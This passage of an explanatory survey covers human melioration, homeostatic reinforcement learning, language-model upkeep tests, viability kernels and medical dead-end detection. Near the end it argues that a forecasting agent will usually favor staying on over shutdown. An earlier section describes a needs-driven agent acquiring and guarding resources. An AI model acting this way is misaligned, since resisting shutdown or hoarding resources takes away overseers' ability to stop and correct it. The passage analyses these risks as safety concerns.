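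These results suggest that many people meliorate mainly because they don't see the later effect of their choices. Looking further ahead wouldn't help them, because someone who thinks the right coin is worth 0.6 cents and the left coin 0.3, whatever they press, will choose the right key even when planning a thousand choices ahead. Preference probably plays some part too. According to Sims and colleagues' review of earlier work, people recovering from drug addiction and people who scored higher on a measure of impulsivity were more likely to meliorate, and no set of instructions had eliminated melioration completely.

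### Practice and the length of a session

In some experiments, people learned to overcome melioration. Tunney and Shanks reported that people stopped choosing impulsively between probabilities after practicing without rewards. In Herrnstein and colleagues' first experiment, people moved closer to the best policy during the session. But in their experiments with waits, people sometimes learned to meliorate more consistently, so practice alone doesn't reliably help. It seems to help most when people can easily compare payoffs and soon see the effects of their choices.

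No session lasted much more than an hour, so longer practice might change the results. Participants also knew when their session would end. In the coin schedule, this makes it worth pressing right for the last five coins, since few later coins remain to lose value, but doing so adds less than a cent to the total. A more serious limitation is that the longest delay in these studies was 20 choices. Bad eating or working habits can take years to do harm, and each instance contributes very little, so people should find their effects much harder to learn from experience.

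Participants also can't enjoy the money they earn until the session is over, whereas a drink or a rest feels good immediately. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often people choose a pleasant option despite knowing it will have bad consequences later.

### Predicting forward and working backward

People who know how events follow one another can forecast several steps ahead. The participants in *The brain hierarchically represents the past and future during multistep anticipation* (2024) did so accurately, though they took longer to forecast more distant events. But people don't always plan forward. Paul Sharp, a psychologist who studied this with colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Yale, told Medical Xpress (2024) that the usual models of planning did not fit everyday experience.

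*Why people predict backward or forward* describes six studies. It starts with a paper maze that has many dead ends and one route to the exit. Tracing forward from the entrance leads into the dead ends, while tracing back from the exit avoids them. More generally, the paper argues that working backward takes fewer predictions when possible future events outnumber possible starting points, and that working forward takes fewer when the starting points outnumber the events.

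To test this, the researchers had people learn how emojis on a screen led to other emojis with certain probabilities. The researchers then told them which emojis carried large rewards and asked them to choose the actions most likely to lead to those emojis. Participants got no feedback during this test, so they had to rely on what they had learned.

Both methods can lead to the same choice, so the researchers made some starting emojis more common than others during learning. Suppose a star appears first in 90 of 100 trials and leads to a trident half the time, while a moon appears first in 10 trials and leads to a trident 80 percent of the time. The learner sees 45 tridents after stars and 8 after moons. A person who predicts forward picks the moon because it is more likely to lead to a trident. A person who works backward from the trident remembers that 85 percent of tridents followed a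 star, and picks the star. Working backward saves effort but favors familiar starting points, even when others are more likely to lead to the trident.

People's choices showed that they worked backward when there were more future emojis than starting ones, and predicted forward when there were fewer. Their choices followed the same pattern when they had to plan two actions instead of one.

The experimenters supplied the goal in these tests, and nothing that happened after people reached it affected the score. The results therefore show how people find a route to a goal, but not how they choose the goal or whether they consider what comes after it. If people plan the same way outside the laboratory, they will tend to work backward from the goal when their actions could lead to many outcomes.

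## Keeping needs within range instead of reaching a goal

People in the emoji experiments were finished once they reached the goal, but an animal has to keep its temperature, water and blood sugar near certain levels all its life. These quantities keep drifting, so it has to eat and drink again and again. Biologists call this upkeep homeostasis, and the desired level of each quantity its set point. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a simulated agent of this kind, whose program runs indefinitely because homeostasis never ends.

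### Reward as a fall in drive

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that things are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reinforcement learning problem. If $h_i$ is the present level of a quantity and $h_i^*$ is its set point, the animal's drive is

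$$D(H) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

where $H$ stands for all the levels together, and $n$ and $m$ are constants. Drive is zero when every quantity is at its set point. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose that $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, and that an animal is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water. Its drive is $\sqrt{3^4 + 1^4} = 9.06$. A bite that adds 1 unit of food lowers the drive to 4.12, for a reward of 4.93. The second bite gives a reward of 2.71 and the third 0.41. The fourth takes the animal past its set point and gives a reward of −0.41. If the animal were also 3 units short of water, the first bite would give a reward of only 2.88.

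Keramati and Gutkin chose constants with $n > m > 1$ because the formula then fits animal behavior. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier or the portions are larger, and a strong need weakens the appeal of things that satisfy other needs. The formula also makes the agent avoid risk, since one large deviation is worse than several small ones.

### Why the agent has to discount

Suppose the same animal can make up its 3 missing units of food with one meal and its 1 missing unit of water with one drink, but can do only one of these per step. The table compares eating first with drinking first, and the last column uses a discount factor of 0.9.

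| Plan | Drive after one step | First reward | Second reward | Total | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then drink | 1 | 8.06 | 1 | 9.06 | 8.96 |
| Drink, then eat | 9 | 0.06 | 9 | 9.06 | 8.16 |

Without discounting, the two plans are equally good, although one leaves the animal hungry for longer. The rewards cancel in the same way as changes in a potential, so only the starting and final drives matter. With discounting, the agent prefers to remove the larger need first. In general, the discounted total is

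$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D(H_{t+1})$$

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it maximizes discounted reward by minimizing discounted deviation from the set points. Keramati and Gutkin proved this for paths that end exactly at the set point. The same algebra works for paths that never end, provided the drive stays bounded. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) gives a corresponding proof for agents that act continuously instead of in steps.

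Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals have to discount future rewards to stay healthy, but this follows from their choice to reward changes in drive. An agent that maximized its average reward would be indifferent between starving and being well fed, because the drive's average change is zero under any behavior that keeps it bounded. If the reward on every step were the negative of the drive, $-D$, the agent would minimize its average drive without discounting.

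Discounting also leaves the agent open to traps, as in the work-or-indulge problem. Suppose a hungry agent with a drive of 4 can remove it now by eating a contaminated meal, or one step later by eating a safe one. The contaminated meal later raises the drive to 10 permanently. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent still eats the contaminated meal if this harm begins 550 or more steps later.

The model also assumes that the agent knows its own levels exactly, that the set points never move, and that each outcome simply adds to the levels. The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated bodily quantity, so it does not explain why animals seek company or novelty. Keramati and Gutkin note that survival may be a means to reproduction, which is why a parent may sacrifice itself for its young.

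### Acting before the need arises

Because the agent counts future rewards, it can learn to prevent a deviation that hasn't happened yet. Keramati and Gutkin fit their model to a 1980 experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham, who gave rats a daily injection of ethanol after a distinctive cue. Ethanol lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm up in advance.

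The simulated agents could respond to the cue by raising their temperature or by doing nothing. They learned to raise it because their temperature then deviated less from its set point after the ethanol. Raising it at the cue moves it away from the set point, so an agent that only corrected present deviations would never choose to do so.

Learning from experience is more dangerous near the limits of survival. A body that passes 45 degrees Celsius can't recover, so an animal can't learn to avoid that state by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin tested this with agents that knew nothing at first and could raise or lower a single level by one unit per trial. A long run of moves in one direction is unlikely at first, and each harmful move makes the agent less likely to repeat it. One agent started 30 units from its set point and never got more than 40 units away in a million trials. Among 100,000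 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61 units.

This helps protect against dangers that get worse gradually. But no level was fatal in the simulation, and if 60 units had been, at least one agent would have died. The agents also received a warning at every step away from the set point. The contaminated meal gives no warning like this, because it lowers the drive at first.

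### When taste is wrong about nourishment

Digestion is slow, so an animal that waited for food to reach its blood would have trouble learning which action had helped. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate the nourishment in advance. If the estimate is $\hat K$ and the real effect is $K$, the reward depends on the estimate, but the body changes by the real amount:

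$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + \hat K_t) \qquad\qquad H_{t+1} = H_t + K_t$$

Taste is therefore a stand-in for nourishment, and it works as long as the estimates are right on average. Saccharin tastes sweet but has no calories. Suppose the animal that lacks 3 units of food and 1 of water mistakes a taste of saccharin for a unit of food. It receives a reward of 4.93, but its drive remains at 9.06, so the next taste brings another 4.93. Ten tastes bring 49 points, while real food and water together could bring at most 9.06. The rewards no longer cancel, so the animal can keep collecting them, like the boat that circled in the lagoon.

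A real animal might learn that the sweet taste brings no nourishment and lower its estimate. Keramati and Gutkin allow for such learning, but where evolution has fixed the link between a taste and its expected benefit, experience may correct the estimate slowly or not at all.

Their main evidence that reward and nourishment can occur separately is an experiment on thirsty birds that McFarland published in 1969. The birds first learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly to the stomach in the other. Birds that could taste the water soon switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. The other birds never switched to the yellow key, although it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

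The model reproduces both results. It also fits the finding that birds stopped seeking water after the same total amount, whether all of it came through the mouth or some came through the tube. In the model, the water a bird senses determines how rewarding a peck is, and the water that reaches its body determines when it stops. The model therefore predicts that birds would reach their set point sooner if more of the water came through the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin leave this prediction for others to test.

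A pleasant taste can also keep an animal eating after its need is gone. Keramati and Gutkin model this by adding a fixed bonus $T$ to the reward for each bite of very tasty food. With a single need and a drive equal to the squared deviation, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$, where $K$ is the amount each bite supplies. If $K$ is 1 and $T$ is 4, the set point is in effect 2 units higher. In the simulations, agents given ordinary food settled at the set point, and those given tasty food settled above it. The researchers added the bonus to produce overeating, so this result shows that taste could explain overeating but is little evidence that it does.

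### Living with an agent that has needs

In online debates about AI, some people argue that agents with several bounded needs would be better to live with than agents with one unlimited aim. If an agent needs water and stops once it has enough, others can predict that it might turn on them when it is thirsty and they stand between it and the water. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible might cooperate for decades and then betray its partners for a gain of 0.01 percent, and they would need to understand its whole plan to predict that. People who make this argument concede that an agent with bounded needs may also betray its allies, but they think the allies would have a better chance of seeing it coming.

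How far this helps depends on how the agent treats future needs. Keramati and Gutkin's agent minimizes all its expected deviations, including those far in the future. If a larger water tank would reduce its risk of running dry from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the agent has a reason to acquire the tank and then to guard it. Its interest in securing water has no limit, even though it needs only a limited amount. A designer could have the agent act only when its forecast falls outside an acceptable range. This would limit hoarding, but the agent would also accept some risks it could have removed.

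Critics in the same debates object that bounded agents are easy to manipulate, since anyone who can falsify the signals they regulate can control what they do. Saccharin is a mild example, because it tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Defenders reply that an agent with an unlimited aim can also be manipulated wherever its model of the world is wrong.

### Language models on upkeep tasks

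An agent can also receive an upkeep task in words. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two large language models (programs that generate text one piece at a time). Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps on each task. At every step, the model received the current quantities and its rewards as text and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

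Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a set point, but often failed with two. Each quantity had a target of 100 and moved up or down at random, and the model could add to either but not subtract. Adding whatever was missing and otherwise waiting would have been enough. Unlike the people who meliorated, the models could see the state they were affecting. Yet in some runs they handled both quantities well for dozens of steps and then kept adding to one that was already far too high.

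Another task had no set points. The model could harvest 10 units per step, divided between two resources. Each further unit of a resource was worth less than the last, so the best policy was to keep the totals balanced. Some runs included a hint to do so. The table shows four of the failures that Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected.

| Task and model | What the model did | Result at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
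| Two set points, GPT-4o-mini | Kept adding to B from step 42, though B was soon well above target | B was 227 above its target |
| Two set points, GPT-4o-mini | Added more and more to B, reaching 325 units in one step | B was 10,978 above its target |
| Balanced harvest without hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harvested only A from step 11 | A had 1,076 units and B had 154 |
| Balanced harvest with hint, GPT-4o-mini | Harvested only B from step 6 | A had 125 units and B had 1,105 |

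The remaining task was to harvest potatoes that grew back faster when more were left. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many, while GPT-4o-mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested too few. At the end of one run, it was still cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, although the instructions asked for steady consumption.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates. They published the logs and say they aimed to classify the failures. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same tests, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern because the runs went wrong at different times and favored different quantities. They add that some runs succeeded to the end, that the hint helped considerably, and that models which had gone wrong usually did not recover. A count of failures would have avoided the problems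 with averages. Without one, the selected examples show which failures can happen but not how often they do.

The researchers compare the behavior to that of an agent that maximizes one quantity without limit. They offer several explanations. One is that training adds up different goals in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one of them. Another is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent answers. This fits the most extreme run well, because its additions to B rose by exactly 5 each time over long stretches. A text predictor could continue that series without anything like a desire for more B. A later abstract of *BioBlue* favors this explanation but leaves open why the runaway behavior appeared only when there were several objectives.

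No independent replication appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest related evidence is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. As Pihlakas and colleagues summarize it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs and rarely recovered. In both projects, the failures did not seem to come from running out of room for the message history. All the models named here are now well behind the best available, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They are better evidence that short tests can miss failures in ongoing tasks, since a 40-step test would have missed the run that went wrong at step 42.

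### Choosing another goal when one is finished

A homeostatic agent whose needs are all met has little to do until a level drifts. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) considers agents that choose new goals for themselves. Such an agent scores possible goals by a standing criterion, called a subjective function, and the scores depend on the agent's own state, such as what it has already learned.

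In the simplest version, each goal $g$ is a state that gives 1 point for every step the agent spends there. An agent that chose goals by their value alone would repeatedly pick the nearest one it could reach. Gershman therefore wants a goal to lose its appeal once the agent has mastered it. His proposal is to choose goals by expected prediction error, which measures how much better things will go than the agent's present estimates suggest. The error on one step is

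$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat V_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat V_g(s_t)$$

where $R_g$ is the reward under that goal and $\hat V_g$ is the agent's estimate of state value. If the estimates stay fixed during the sum, the intermediate terms cancel as they do for potentials:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\right] = V_g(s_0) - \hat V_g(s_0)$$

Suppose that pursuing the exit of a maze is actually worth 90 points but the agent estimates 40. The exit then scores the difference, 50. Once the agent has learned the route and its estimate is 90, the exit scores zero and the agent moves on. A goal that it correctly believes to be out of reach also scores zero. A homeostatic need also stops driving the agent's choices once it is met, but it returns when the level falls. A mastered goal stays unattractive unless the agent's estimates become too low again.

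Gershman cites suggestive evidence from people. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people said they were. People also tend to choose tasks at which they are improving. But his proposal is not yet a practical algorithm. Its main difficulty is that the agent has to know how wrong its estimate is to score a goal, and if it knew that, it could correct the estimate. The agent would therefore need an indirect sign of the error, such as recent progress on similar goals.

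The criterion, as written, doesn't avoid traps. Suppose two rooms are each ten steps away, and the door of one locks permanently behind the agent. For either goal, the agent earns the most by going in and staying, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ both rooms have a value of 90.4. If its estimate for both is zero, they also have the same score. The locked door matters only after the agent has learned the room's value and needs a new goal, because it can't reach one from inside. Gershman also considers a mixture of prediction error and ordinary value, but this gives the rooms the same score too, since their values are equal.

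An agent that planned several goals ahead could predict that the locked room would keep it from reaching any later goals. Planning this way would fit Gershman's aim of having agents master a wide range of goals, but the formula scores one goal at a time. He does discuss agents that learn to enjoy something fatal, such as falling off a cliff, and expects they would not survive long. Natural selection can remove such preferences from a species over generations, but that doesn't help an agent already in the locked room.

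## Forecasting the point of no return

An agent can avoid a state it can't escape only if it recognizes the danger before entering, and a short forecast may not reveal it. Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 meters per second and can't steer around it. Braking slows the car by 5 meters per second every second, so it needs four seconds and 40 meters to stop. If the wall is 35 meters away, a crash is already certain. But a one-second forecast doesn't show the crash, because after one second of braking the car is still 17.5 meters from the wall. It hits the wall after about 2.6 seconds, at 7 meters per second.

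With speed $v$ and braking rate $a$, the crash is certain whenever the distance to the wall is less than

$$\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car that is heading toward a wall and can brake at 5 meters per second squared needs 10 meters to stop from 10 meters per second, and 160 meters from 40. Stopping from 20 meters per second takes four seconds. A car that starts braking slightly too late at that speed has nearly stopped when it hits the wall, so a forecast has to cover almost four seconds to reveal every unavoidable crash.

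### States with no way out

Fraichard and Asama named this situation in robotics in *Inevitable collision states*. A robot is in an inevitable collision state if it will eventually hit an obstacle whatever path it follows. These states are traps in the sense used for the work-or-indulge problem, with collisions as the bad states. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle traveling at 100 kilometers per hour, 2 meters from a large wall. With the brakes described above, it would need 77 meters to stop. At low speeds, the region of inevitable collision is hardly larger than the obstacle, but it grows sharply as the speed rises.

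Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed from the 1970s, applies to anything that has to stay within limits, such as an animal's temperature or a fish stock. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. For a car approaching an obstacle, the kernel contains every combination of speed and distance to the obstacle that leaves enough room to stop.

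Moving obstacles make the kernel much harder to find, because the robot also has to predict where they will go. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations either forbid too much or fail to guarantee safety. The paper's algorithm achieved permanent safety in only two special cases.

### Removing states until nothing changes

If the agent knows what each action can lead to, a simple procedure finds the kernel. It starts with the set $K_0$ of all states that are not bad, then removes every state in which no action is sure to lead to a state still in the set:

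$$K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action is sure to lead from } s \text{ into } K_k\}$$

It repeats this until a pass removes nothing. One version of the work-or-indulge problem has four states and gives the agent some chance of recovering after it indulges.

| State | Possible actions |
|---|---|
| Working | Work and remain, or indulge and go to Pleasure |
| Pleasure | Wait and go to Last good step, or try to recover, which leads to Working 90 percent of the time and to Last good step otherwise |
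| Last good step | Every action leads to Loss |
| Loss | Every action leads to Loss |

Loss is the bad state, so the procedure starts with the other three. The first pass removes Last good step, which leads only to Loss. It keeps Pleasure because neither of its actions can lead directly to Loss. The second pass removes Pleasure, because waiting there leads to Last good step and trying to recover does so 10 percent of the time. The third pass changes nothing, because an agent in Working can keep working. The kernel is therefore Working alone, and the agent has to avoid indulging to stay there. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an action kernel-preserving if it keeps the next state in the kernel under every disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Every state in the kernel has at least one such action.

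After $k$ passes, the remaining states are those from which the agent can be sure of avoiding bad states for $k$ more steps. The procedure continues for as many passes as the problem needs, whereas any fixed look-ahead can miss a consequence that is delayed long enough. With finitely many states it has to stop, because every pass except the last removes at least one. Wang and Zhang (2026) proved in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, under some continuity conditions, the sets of remaining states also shrink to the kernel when there are infinitely many states.

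Requiring certainty can exclude far too much. The procedure removed Pleasure even though it is not a trap, since the agent can usually recover from it. If working carried a one-in-a-million risk of loss, the procedure would remove every state. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore requires the agent to stay safe only with high probability and for a limited number of steps. That may be enough for a short task, but small risks add up for a continuing agent. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per step, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100,000 steps and practically no chance of surviving a million.

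The calculation also takes a lot of computing power. A computer has to divide continuous quantities such as speed into a grid, and each additional quantity multiplies the number of cells. With 50 values per quantity, three quantities produce 125,000 cells and six produce almost 16 billion.

### A short forecast with a safe end

An agent can stay safe without computing the whole kernel if it knows a few states where it can remain. In predictive control, a controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from its new state. To make this safe in the long run, engineers require each plan to end in a state the system can hold forever, such as a standstill.

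Suppose the car plans five seconds ahead in one-second steps, and every plan has to end at a standstill without hitting the wall. It starts 110 meters from the wall at 20 meters per second. Driving on for one second and then braking for four takes 60 meters, so the car can drive on at 110, 90 and 70 meters. At 50 meters, it has no room for another second of driving. But the rest of the plan it made at 70 meters, which is to brake for four seconds, still works. The car follows it and stops 10 meters from the wall.

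The same argument works for any system whose model is accurate. Suppose yesterday's plan consisted of the actions $a_1, a_2, \dots, a_N$ and ended in a state that the action $h$ can hold. Today, after carrying out $a_1$, the controller can use the plan

$$a_2, \dots, a_N, h$$

This plan has the right length, avoids the bad states and ends in the same safe state. If the controller has a valid plan on the first day, it therefore has one on every later day, a property engineers call recursive feasibility. The controller can choose a better plan whenever it finds one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes the viability kernel as the largest set of states that allows recursive feasibility.

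A shorter forecast now reduces the car's speed instead of its safety. With five-second plans, the car can drive at 20 meters per second because it has four seconds left to brake after the first second. Two-second plans would limit it to 5 meters per second. The standstill is a stand-in goal, but the car follows a plan all the way to a standstill only when it has no better option.

The designer has to check that the system can remain in the end state. A car can't safely stop on a railway crossing, and an airplane can't stop in the air. An airplane can circle, but only until its fuel runs out, so circling is a safe end state only if a landing follows. A designer can check directly for such problems, but if the forecast ends with a value estimate instead, they may appear only as a slightly wrong number.

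### Prediction errors and safety margins

The guarantee assumes that the car arrives exactly where it predicted. If a wet road reduces its braking rate from 5 to 4, the car needs 50 meters to stop instead of 40. A planner that allows for wet roads has to stay out of those extra 10 meters even on dry days, when it could use them safely.

Errors also build up over a forecast. Suppose that each step adds an error of up to $e$, and that the system multiplies any existing error by $L$ on the next step. After $n$ steps, the error can be as large as

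$$e + Le + \dots + L^{n-1}e = e\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L$ is 1, it is $ne$. The table gives the largest possible error in meters when each step adds at most 0.1 meters.

| Steps ahead | $L = 0.5$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.60 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 18.67 |

To guarantee that the car avoids an obstacle, the planner has to keep the whole range of possible positions clear of it. Suppose a gap in a barrier leaves 1 meter of room on each side of the car. With $L = 1.2$, the possible error exceeds 1 meter at the seventh step, so the planner rejects every route that reaches the gap after the sixth step. The car might have passed through easily on one of those routes, because it would have corrected its course on the way.

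A better planner includes those corrections in its forecast. If the steering removes half of any deviation at each step, $L$ is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 0.2 meters, so the planner can accept the gap at any distance. But steering can't correct for weak brakes. If the margins are large enough, standing still may be the only plan a controller can accept, which is safe but doesn't work when the car has to reach a destination.

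### Medical dead ends

In many real problems, nobody can write down what each action leads to. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) tried to find states of no return from the hospital records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A medical dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compares it to a dead-end road, where every foot after the turn is already part of the dead end.

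The researchers used two value functions, neither of them discounted. For the first, $Q_D$, a patient's death gives a reward of −1 and everything else gives zero. For the second, $Q_R$, recovery gives 1 and everything else gives zero. If the values are exact, $-Q_D$ is the lowest probability of death that remains after a treatment, assuming the best possible care from then on. It has three parts:

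$$-Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

Here $P_D$ is the chance that treatment $a$ leads to a dead end, and $F_D$ is the chance that the patient dies immediately. $M_D$ is the chance that neither happens but the patient dies later despite the best care. Suppose a treatment has a 50 percent chance of leading to a dead end and a 10 percent chance of immediate death, and a quarter of the remaining 40 percent of patients die later despite the best care. The total is $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, so $Q_D$ is −0.7. In a dead end, every treatment has a value of −1.

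The security condition limits how often a policy may choose a treatment. If $\pi(s,a)$ is the probability of choosing treatment $a$ in state $s$, then

$$\pi(s,a) \leq 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

The treatment in the example may be chosen at most 30 percent of the time. Capping treatments this way guarantees that one with at least an 80 percent chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death is chosen at most 20 percent of the time. The condition shows which treatments to avoid without identifying the best one, which is much harder with limited data. But it offers no guidance inside a dead end, where it limits every treatment to zero percent even though the doctor still has to do something.

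#### What the researchers found

The records came from a Boston hospital and covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. For every four hours of a patient's care, they listed 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Fatemi and colleagues trained neural networks on three quarters of the patients, tested them on a fifth, and used the rest to check the training.

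A red flag meant that $Q_D$ was at or below −0.25 and $Q_R$ was at or below 0.75. Both the treatments patients received and the patients' states could be flagged, with each state's values taken as the median over the 25 treatments. The table gives the percentage flagged among test patients whose stays were long enough.

| Hours before the end of the record | Treatments: patients who died | Treatments: survivors | States: patients who died | States: survivors |
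|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 24 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 12.8 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.3 |

False alarms were rare, but most patients who died were not flagged, even four hours before death. Longer-lasting flags were more informative. About a third of the patients who died had a red flag for roughly eight hours or more, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors.

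The researchers conclude that dead ends exist in these data, but a red flag is far from proof of one. A value of −0.25 means an estimated 25 percent chance of death with the best care, whereas a dead end has a value of −1. In a small grid world where the researchers knew which states were dead ends, a threshold of −0.7 separated most dead ends from the other states. Because the flag uses the median, up to 12 of the 25 treatments could also have values above the threshold in a flagged state, while in a dead end every treatment fails.

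A second analysis supports a more modest reading. It covered 151 patients with at least 24 hours of records before their first red or yellow flag (yellow is a looser warning) and 16 hours after it. Survivors and patients who died had similar values before the flag and diverged afterwards. Seventy-seven of the 151 survived, so a first flag did not mean certain death. That may make the flag more useful, since a warning given after a patient has entered a true dead end comes too late.

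#### Whether the treatments caused the deaths

Fatemi and colleagues also found that patients often received treatments with worse estimated values than the best five of the 25. They suggest that better treatments were available and that some of those chosen may have helped push patients into dead ends. We can't confirm this from the records. Doctors give stronger drugs to patients who are getting worse, so a drug can be associated with death even if it helps. The use of fluids and blood-pressure drugs rose sharply at about the time the values began to fall, which is consistent with either explanation.

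The researchers argue that the two groups were not inherently different, because their values and a standard score of organ failure were similar before the flag. But patients with similar scores may still differ in ways that a doctor notices and the database doesn't record. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes the recorded state as an imperfect picture of the patient's condition. Outcomes are also a noisy guide to the quality of care. *medR* (2026), a paper on rewards for clinical learning systems, points out that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care.

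Fatemi and colleagues treated the last record of each patient who died as the moment of death. In some cases, that record marked when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A network trained on such cases may rate a condition as hopeless partly because doctors or families had judged it so.

#### An earlier warning

The original method uses average outcomes, which can hide a small chance of a very bad one. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) estimates the whole distribution of outcomes and averages only the worst share of it. For example, if a treatment leads to death in 5 percent of cases, its average value is −0.05, but the average over the worst tenth of cases is −0.5. The method also adds a penalty that lowers the values of treatments rarely seen in the data.

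They tested this on 6,188 sepsis patients from a newer version of the same database. The new method gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average than the original. They also compared how well each method separated patients who died from survivors, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The new method averaged 0.79 and the original scored 0.66. Most of this gain doesn't require the full distribution, because adding only the penalty to the original method raised its score to 0.77.

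The new method also flagged survivors earlier, which makes its earlier warnings less impressive. Killian and colleagues do not claim that any treatment caused an outcome. As of October 2026, neither method appears to have a published test at another hospital. Both research groups warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

### Learning a safe set without a final state

The values are easier to learn because hospital stays end. In the model, recovery is a final state with no later risk of death, so its value is fixed and the network can work backward from it. A continuing agent that avoids disaster never reaches such a state.

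Without discounting, the Bellman equation can also have more than one solution. In the four-state example, suppose entering Loss gives −1 and everything else gives zero. Working should have a value of zero because the agent can work forever. But the equation requires only that Working's value equal the best value available from its next states, one of which is Working itself. Values of −0.5 and −1 therefore also satisfy it, and −1 would make the safe state look like a dead end.

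Discounting leaves only one solution, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a disaster 500 steps away has a value of only −0.007, which a small error in a neural network can hide. Wang and Zhang instead trained networks to imitate the removal procedure. Each network learns from recorded steps whether a state leads safely into the set that the previous network kept. The answers are yes or no, so they don't shrink with distance.

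Wang and Zhang tested their system on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer, with a round obstacle in its way. The car can't stop, so it stays safe by driving away or circling. They trained the system on 200,000 recorded steps and compared its safe set with one computed on a grid. They also tested two earlier methods: FISOR, which learns discounted values from the same records, and FVI, which uses the car's known equations of motion.

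| Method | Safe states wrongly rejected | Unsafe states wrongly accepted | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.62% | 0.42% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 5.52% | 0.00% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 0.91% | 0.21% | 2,985 seconds |

FISOR rejected nine times as many safe states as the new method but accepted no unsafe ones. If an agent cannot recover from even one crash, avoiding unsafe states may be worth having fewer safe states available.

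During learning, a later pass may remove an unsafe state that the network wrongly kept, but a safe state that it wrongly removed never returns, and states that depend on that state for an escape may disappear too. Wang and Zhang therefore protect any state from which a recorded run stayed safe for at least as many steps as there have been passes. Without this protection, their agents earned less reward and broke the safety rules more often on eight robot tasks.

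The full system kept its average safety cost within the limit on each of 17 simulated robot and driving tasks. The cost averaged 3 to 4 percent of the limit, the lowest of the seven methods compared, but it was still above zero on most tasks, so the agents were not completely safe. The system uses a learned estimate to check each proposed action. When an action fails the check, the agent takes the nearby alternative with the lowest predicted cost, even if none is safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* similarly acknowledges that a learned safety filter doesn't always restrict an agent to actions that keep it safe.

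Relying on recorded data can also make these methods overlook escapes. Apart from the protected states, Wang and Zhang's system keeps a state only if it estimates at least a 10 percent chance that the actions people or programs usually took there lead safely onward. If the recorded agents almost never used a good escape from a state, the system is likely to treat that state as a point of no return.

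## Shutdown as the one final state

A forecasting agent that avoids points of no return may also avoid being shut down. A continuing agent has no planned end, but people can usually turn it off. If nobody turns it back on, shutdown is a final state, and often the only one the agent can reach. An agent that judges actions by their long-run consequences will compare shutdown with everything it could do if it stayed on. Several theorems suggest that it will usually favor staying on, which would make forecasting dangerous for anyone who later needs to stop the agent.

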